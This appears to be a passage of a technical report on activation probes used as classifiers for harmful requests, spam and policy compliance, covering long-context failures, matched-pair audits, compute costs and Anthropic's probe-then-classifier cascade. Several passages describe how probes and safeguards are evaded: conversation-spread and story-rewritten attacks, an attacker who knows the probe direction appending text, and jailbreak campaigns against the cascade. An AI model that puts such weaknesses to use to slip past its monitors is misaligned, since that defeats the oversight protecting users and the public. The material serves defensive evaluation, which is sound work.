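| Attack in 40 tokens | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
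| Same attack in 100,000 tokens | −1.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless, 100,000 tokens, one odd token | −1.0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The mean detects the attack in the short text but not in the long one. The maximum and the moving average detect it in both, but they also flag the harmless text because one odd token is enough to trigger them. The window requires high scores on several neighbouring tokens.

Odd tokens become a serious problem as texts get longer. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, a classifier that uses the highest token score flags 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

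Learned attention over the whole text doesn't avoid the dilution. Even if each of 20 attack tokens gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get only about 2% of the total weight in a text of 900,000 tokens.

The results on Gemini follow the same pattern. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary texts flagged | Weighted error |
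|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Attention in a sliding window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

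Training on long texts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much computing, because the activations for those texts don't fit in the processors' memory. The sliding window worked nearly as well without long training texts, and the researchers selected it for further experiments. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary texts, so the choice between similar-looking rules matters a great deal. The cutoffs came from short texts, so the table doesn't show how much a separate cutoff for long texts would have helped.

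The selected probe's weighted error of 2.64% was somewhat worse than the 2.04% of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the uncertainty is large. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. Training another 100 could have produced a noticeably better or worse best probe, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The sliding window's advantage over the older probe designs is much more certain than its rank among the best classifiers.

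The ranking also depends on the weights. The paper gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but its published totals match a weight of 2. A weight of 5 would make the error about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. When the researchers instead counted misses a fifth as heavily and chose new cutoffs, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%. With those weights, an attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks had the same weighted error as prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.94%. An operator should look at each error rate separately before combining them.

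The selected probe solved the length problem, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash in both cases. The training data included only 41 conversations that turned into attacks. But the probe missed fewer attacks disguised with known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.4% against 8.7%) and flagged fewer harmless security questions.

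### Harmless requests on dangerous topics

A request from an incident-response team analysing malware uses much the same vocabulary as one from a criminal who wants to deploy it. The July audit *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. Language models drafted 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all. The main results come from a set of 70 pairs.

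The probes used the difference of means between 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, on five models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Schwarz set each cutoff to catch about 95% of harmful requests from the original collection, then left it unchanged.

| Measure | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
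| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, a collection designed to identify classifiers that flag requests just for containing alarming words. The probes could pass this test and still flag legitimate security work.

The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its harmless twin in 83–93% of pairs. But scores varied between topics, so no single cutoff worked for all the pairs. Even with cutoffs chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests.

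These probes had two weaknesses. Their activations were pooled by taking the maximum of each entry, which Kantamneni and colleagues had found to work poorly, and their harmless training examples could be told apart from the harmful ones largely by topic. Covariance-corrected probes trained with mean pooling on a more varied set of about 3,000 requests did much better, catching 87–97% of harmful requests and flagging 13–26% of the harmless twins. Training directly on matched pairs raised the AUC to 0.980–0.995 on three of the models, so those models' activations contained the information needed to tell the twins apart.

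Word-based classifiers trained on the original requests also failed on the pairs, with an AUC of at most 0.567, compared with at least 0.976 on the broad test. When trained on the pairs, they reached 0.95, so the paired requests still differed in vocabulary, which may partly explain the probes' recovery. Schwarz did not test a fine-tuned safety classifier. However, a recent OpenAI model used to check the labels judged each request alone and agreed with 94% of the labels, which suggests that a strong prompted model would have done well. All the requests were in English and none came from real traffic.

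### Rules that detectors ignore

Companies also use classifiers to check whether something breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long they may keep personal data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such classifiers use the rule at all.

The researchers began with descriptions of cases from 20 areas of regulation, each with the relevant rule attached. A difference-of-means probe on Llama 3.2 1B had an AUC of 0.952. The AUC was 0.955 when they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, and the same with a rule from an unrelated area. It fell to 0.563 with the rule alone.

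Ignoring the rule isn't necessarily a mistake on this data, because the violations simply sound bad. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews separated them from the compliant cases with an AUC of 0.914. The researchers therefore wrote a second test in which neither the rule nor the case gives away the answer. This invented example has the same structure:

| Rule | Records kept for 30 days | Records kept for 400 days |
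|---|---|---|
| Delete records within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep records for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so a classifier has to combine them. The researchers made 200 sets of four.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 |
| Probes trained on the earlier cases | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe trained on the new cases | 0.670 |
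| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 |
| Prompted 8B model, immediate answer | 0.507 |
| Same model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

Separate classifiers did no better than probes here. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have passed, because they have fixed categories and never receive the operator's rule. Latent Policy Guard's failure is more troubling because it is designed to follow a supplied policy. In another test, it cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but replacing a violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct changed only 7% of its verdicts.

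The only method that clearly worked was letting a language model write out its reasoning, although Sadhu and colleagues tried this on just 40 of the sets. Comparing a number in a rule with a number in a case takes several steps. A probe reads activations from one pass over the text, so it depends on the model having already done those steps, which makes it a poor way to enforce a rule that customers can edit.

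The audit also tested ordinary transfer between collections by fitting one direction to ten collections of safety and compliance data and testing it on an eleventh, with each collection held out in turn. The mean AUC was 0.728, the same as for a word-based classifier. When either all the safety data or all the compliance data was left out of training, performance on the missing kind fell to about chance.

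### Reasoning, truth and task format

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems, taken equally from three collections that supposedly require deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation), respectively. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the source collection, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would give.

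This test can't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe was detecting format. All the deduction problems came from one collection, all the induction problems from another and all the abduction problems from a third. Removing the source therefore removes the label too, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that removing only the other two variables would have been more informative. The experiment does show that a perfect score on this data is no evidence that the probe detects reasoning. The researchers didn't test a separate classifier, but one that read the text would have had the same cues. To separate format from reasoning, someone would need to write all three kinds of problem in one format.

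Some probes carry over to new material. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes for truth worked across most of the areas they tested, including logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed on lies told to please the user and on cases where the usual expectation of honesty was reversed. Probes trained on all the areas together performed strongly again.

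A probe for truth might only detect how probable a sentence is, since true statements tend to be more probable. A comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* describes a way to rule this out using negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", because the true ones tend to be less probable. Probes on Llama 2 70B still often classified these statements correctly, so they can't rely on probability alone.

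### Checks to run before using a probe

An operator can test for each of these failures fairly cheaply. The table applies the checks to a spam filter.

| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Held-out sources | Train on all sources of mail except one, test on that one, and repeat for each source |
| Matched hard negatives | Pair each spam message with a legitimate one on the same subject, such as a fake invoice and a real one |
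| Other languages | Test on messages that people wrote in each language the service handles, as well as on translations |
| Other lengths | Insert known spam at the start, middle and end of long threads, and test long threads without spam |
| Word-count baseline | Train a word-based classifier on the same data and run it through every other check |

The cutoff should stay fixed throughout, because a deployed filter has only one, and AUC can be high even when that cutoff is bad. In Schwarz's audit, the probes ranked most pairs correctly but still flagged most of the harmless requests. The operator should report the worst result for any source or language alongside the average.

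The language check needs both translated messages and real ones. Translations isolate the effect of language, as with the "living room" feature in French, while real messages also differ in subject.

If the word-based classifier matches the probe on a check, that check may be too easy to show that the probe detects anything beyond the words themselves. The operator may as well use the word-based classifier if it matches the probe on every check, including the matched pairs. Fine-tuned or prompted alternatives should go through the same checks, since separate classifiers also failed several of them.

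When a probe fails a check, the best remedy is usually to add training examples of the kind it got wrong. This worked for long texts, matched pairs and truth. More examples from the original source may not help. Adding emails, for instance, did not improve spam detection on SMS. After adding the new kind of example, the operator needs fresh test examples from a different source, because the old ones can no longer be used to tell whether the probe has learned the concept or only one more dataset.

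These checks don't cover people who deliberately try to get past the filter, such as spammers who keep rewording a message until it gets through. When Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several responses, an attacker who knew the probe's direction could remove its entire advantage by adding text to a response.

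## Cost and use in deployed systems

Whether a probe that passes these checks is worth running depends mainly on whether a language model already processes the texts for some other purpose. If one does, the probe adds almost no computation. Otherwise, the operator has to run a language model just to get activations, and a small separate classifier usually takes much less computation.

### When a model already reads the text

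For each token, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* works out the total for a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which it takes to have 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation vector:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A whole language model also needs about two operations per parameter (each weight or constant in the model). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even if Gemma 3 27B had twice as many layers and vectors twice as long, the classifier would still need more than 5,000 times as many operations as the probe. A probe on a single layer needs about 8,000 operations.

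Feature-based probes can lose most of this advantage. Goodfire's autoencoder for Rakuten turned 4,096 activations per token into 32,768 features, which takes 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 268 million operations per token, more than a separate classifier with 100 million parameters needs. Goodfire had to compute every feature because it used a TopK autoencoder. With an autoencoder that gives each feature its own threshold, an operator who needs 128 features can compute only those and use about a million operations per token.

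A probe also can't score a message until the main model has processed it, whereas a separate filter can block spam before that. A main model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, and a filter with 100 million parameters performs about 0.2 billion. The filter therefore reduces total compute if it blocks more than one message in 700. An email assistant that would otherwise summarise a lot of spam could use less compute with a separate filter than with a probe, even though the probe itself adds almost none.

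The operator can also reuse the main model's work by asking that model about the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the same text again. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then writes a brief assessment, which includes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens and the instruction and assessment together have 100, the model processes only 1% more tokens.

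At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes. A 1% false positive rate is too high for blocking users, though it may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

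Self-assessment avoids the usual complaint about prompted classifiers, which is that a second model has to reread everything. Because it takes less compute, an operator who already runs a capable model should compare a probe with self-assessment as well as with a second model.

### When no model is running

Suppose a company wants to filter spam from mail that no language model already processes. It could run Llama 3.1 8B as a sidecar model and probe its activations, or fine-tune a small text classifier with 100 million parameters, about the size of BERT. The table compares the two for a million messages of 200 tokens each, assuming a processor that does 100 trillion useful operations per second.

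| Method | Operations per token | Processor time for a million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier, 100 million parameters | 0.2 billion | 7 minutes |
| Probe on an 8-billion-parameter sidecar | 16 billion | 9 hours |
| Same sidecar, stopped after layer 12 of 32 | about 6 billion | 3 hours |

The sidecar uses 80 times as much processor time as the small classifier, and the probe makes no visible difference to the total. The last row is possible because a probe on layer 12, the layer Goodfire used, doesn't need the later layers to run. A company that gets a million messages a month may still be able to spare nine hours of processor time, but that is hard to justify for spam detection alone.

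A sidecar uses less compute per task as more tasks share it. Separate small classifiers use 0.2 billion operations per token for each task, while the sidecar uses about 16 billion in total, however many probes read it. The sidecar therefore uses less compute when there are at least 81 tasks, or at least about 31 if the operator stops it after layer 12. A sidecar with a billion parameters would use the same compute as separate classifiers at ten tasks, though probes on smaller models have often performed worse.

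This calculation is generous to the sidecar, because one fine-tuned model can handle several tasks. Goodfire's DeBERTa looked for four kinds of personal data at once. If each small classifier covers k tasks, then

break-even number of tasks = k × (sidecar's cost ÷ small classifier's cost).

With four tasks per classifier, the full sidecar breaks even at 320 tasks, and few companies have that many things to detect. Goodfire reports that its probe was 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompted large models with comparable performance, but that range does not include the fine-tuned DeBERTa.

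Goodfire tested its methods on texts split into 128-token sections that overlapped by 32 tokens, partly because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can cause a probe to make errors. Each section after the first covers only 96 new tokens, so splitting a long message this way adds about a third to the sidecar's computation.

### How a cascade works

An operator doesn't have to choose between a cheap classifier and an accurate one. In a cascade, the cheap one handles most of the traffic:

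1. A probe scores every message.
2. Messages that score below a low cutoff go through without further checks.
3. A slower, more accurate classifier reads the rest.
4. The system decides on those messages from the second classifier's score, or from a combination of both scores.

The average cost per message is

C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ is the cost of the second classifier and f is the share of messages passed on. Cunningham and colleagues calculate f from harmless prompts only, because harmful ones are so rare. A spam filter has to count the spam too.

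The probe's cutoff can be much lower than if the probe worked alone, because a false positive only triggers a second check and doesn't block the message. Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. These invented figures show the effect on a million messages, of which 10,000 are spam.

| Stage | Spam remaining | Ordinary messages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
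| Passed on by the probe | 9,800 | 49,500 |
| Flagged by the second classifier | 9,300 | 495 |

By itself, the probe would have a false positive rate of 5%, which is too high for any mail service. The cascade has a false positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 93%. The second classifier runs on only 5.9% of the messages, so the whole system uses about a seventeenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on every message.

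The second classifier cannot catch the 200 spam messages that the probe missed, because it only receives the mail that the probe flags. The operator should therefore choose the probe's cutoff for high recall and accept the false positives. The share of mail passed on, f, also has to stay small. If a busy week of unusual but legitimate mail raises f from 6% to 30%, the second classifier has five times as much mail to process, and the operator needs enough spare capacity to handle it.

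Some cascades use two cutoffs on the probe's score. The system accepts low-scoring messages, blocks very high-scoring ones and sends only the uncertain cases to a second classifier. Google DeepMind used this design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where its best cascade sent 8% of cases to the second classifier. The upper cutoff saves computation on obvious spam, but it needs a very low false positive rate because the probe alone decides to block those messages.

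Probes have worked well in tests as the low-compute stage. McKenzie and colleagues used them this way, and Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

### Why a pair can beat its better member

Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade was often slightly better than its second classifier alone, even though the probe can only reduce the number of messages that the second classifier checks. They think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose the second classifier alone would catch 950 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 100 harmless ones. If the probe gives low scores to 5 of those harmful prompts and 60 of those harmless ones, the second classifier never checks them, so the cascade catches 945 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones.

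Averaging the two scores can help more. Imagine two equally good classifiers. On each, the scores of harmless and harmful texts both have a standard deviation of 1, and harmful texts score 3 points higher on average. If the correlation between the classifiers' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the averaged score is

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

Averaging leaves the 3-point gap unchanged but reduces the random variation around it. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a cutoff that flags 0.1% of harmless texts.

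| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the average | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as one classifier) | 1.00 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 88% |

A second classifier that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first adds little, even if it is just as accurate. This is a reason to pair a probe with a separate text classifier. The probe reads the main model's activations, while the text classifier computes its own representation of the text, so they have different weaknesses.

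*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports evidence that probes and text classifiers complement each other, based on attempts to get round Anthropic's safeguards. A probe and a fine-tuned text classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than two fine-tuned text classifiers did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, so the difference in rankings was probably not just noise in the probe. Averaging the two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The researchers chose the best weights for averaging on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning can't explain the gain.

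### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic described a cascade built on these ideas in January 2026. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It classifies each response together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question.

The system has to work while Claude is still writing, but each training label applies to a whole exchange, which complicates the probe's training. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50% probability of harm.

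The researchers describe their solution for a research probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. If z_t is the averaged score at token t, they then weight the training error at that token by

w_t = e^(z_t) / (the sum over all tokens s of e^(z_s)).

If an exchange has three averaged scores, −3, −3 and 4, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty, even though it scored the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the 4 counts as a serious false alarm. This weighting matches how the probe works in use, where a single high score can interrupt a response.

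The researchers tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get round the safeguards. They set each classifier's cutoff so that it refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as a larger one made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers or were trained without the averaging or the weighting did worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it makes sense to have a second classifier check its decisions.

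In the production system, a probe on Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange. When its score passes a cutoff, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

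The paper compares this system with three earlier ones. The first column of figures sets the computation of the oldest system at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

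The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single classifier. The formula for a cascade's total computation accounts for much of this reduction. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier used about a third as much computation as the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger one's computation. With a probe that uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5%, the total is about 0.055. This is about 8 times less, which matches the paper's reported figure.

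The probe accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction in compute. A newer classifier model and more efficient software had already cut the single classifier's compute to a third. Without that improvement, the reduction would have been closer to 14-fold. That is still very large, and it better indicates what another company might gain by putting a probe in front of an existing classifier.

The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed, but there is no sign that it reduced unnecessary refusals. The paper compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for an earlier system, but the single classifier and the cascade without a probe both refused less than 0.04% of traffic.

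Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This was the lowest rate per attempt of the four systems. The two previous systems allowed two such attacks in 226,000 attempts and five in 569,000, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Determined attackers can sometimes evade probes, as they can other classifiers.

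### Keeping a probe working

The operator needs access to the model's internals in the live service, where the serving software must supply the right layer's activations for the right tokens without slowing the service down. While developing its system, Anthropic found that software bugs could let through attacks that the classifier would otherwise have stopped. A simple precaution is to send known texts through the live service regularly and compare their scores with those from training.

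When the main model changes, the probe usually has to change too, as Duan's tests suggested. The operator can reuse the labelled texts, but has to compute new activations, refit the probe, choose a new cutoff and repeat the checks on unfamiliar data before each release.

Adding a task is easier with probes, because a new probe leaves the existing ones unchanged. A hundred one-layer probes on an 8-billion-parameter model need about 800,000 operations per token, or 0.005% of what the model needs. False alarms are more likely than computation to limit the number of probes. If each of the hundred probes wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag nearly 10% of those messages. Each new probe also needs its own labels and someone to maintain it.

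Probes can easily check a response as the model writes it, because the activations for each token are available immediately. A separate model adds at least the time it takes to process the new text. A cascade adds that delay only to the exchanges it passes to the separate model. The probe also needs very little memory between tokens. Anthropic's probe trains on 16-token windows but uses a moving average in the live system, because a moving average stores only one number. Even a probe with learned attention can update its score from two running totals, the numerator and denominator of its weighted average.

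Training a probe can take far more storage than running one. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer with 4,096 entries take about 8 GB per million tokens. For all 46 layers in the earlier example, they take 377 GB. McKenzie and colleagues found that storage is cheap. For larger jobs, however, the time spent moving the data becomes a serious problem. Anthropic found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them, and could also train several versions of a probe at once on the same fresh activations. For future training, saving the texts is more useful than saving the activations, which are of little use after the model changes.

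The operator may also need to adjust the system after seeing how it affects real users. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update because Claude Fable 5 had been switching too many harmless biology questions to a less capable model, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these switches by about 85%. The size of the reduction suggests that the tests before release were a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter the safeguards.

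### Current use by AI companies

By late 2026, several large AI companies used probes in their safety systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a cascade against harmful uses in cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that appears related to cybersecurity to a separately trained language model, which decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account.

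This probe only has to recognise that a request is about cybersecurity, which is easier than separating attackers from defenders. The task depends mostly on topic, which probes are good at detecting. They can do very badly when a harmful and a legitimate request share a topic, as Schwarz's matched pairs showed. Anthropic leaves that distinction largely to the second classifier, which therefore has to process every legitimate security question too.

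On most of Anthropic's services, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, so a false alarm does less harm to the user, who still gets an answer. Anthropic says it has deliberately kept a wide safety margin and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless work. To measure how often its safeguards block legitimate searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled relevant traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out and had a language model grade the samples.

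Google DeepMind reported in January that its research had informed the use of probes against cyberattacks in publicly available versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its own models for misbehaviour inside the company. The later layers are, in order, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.
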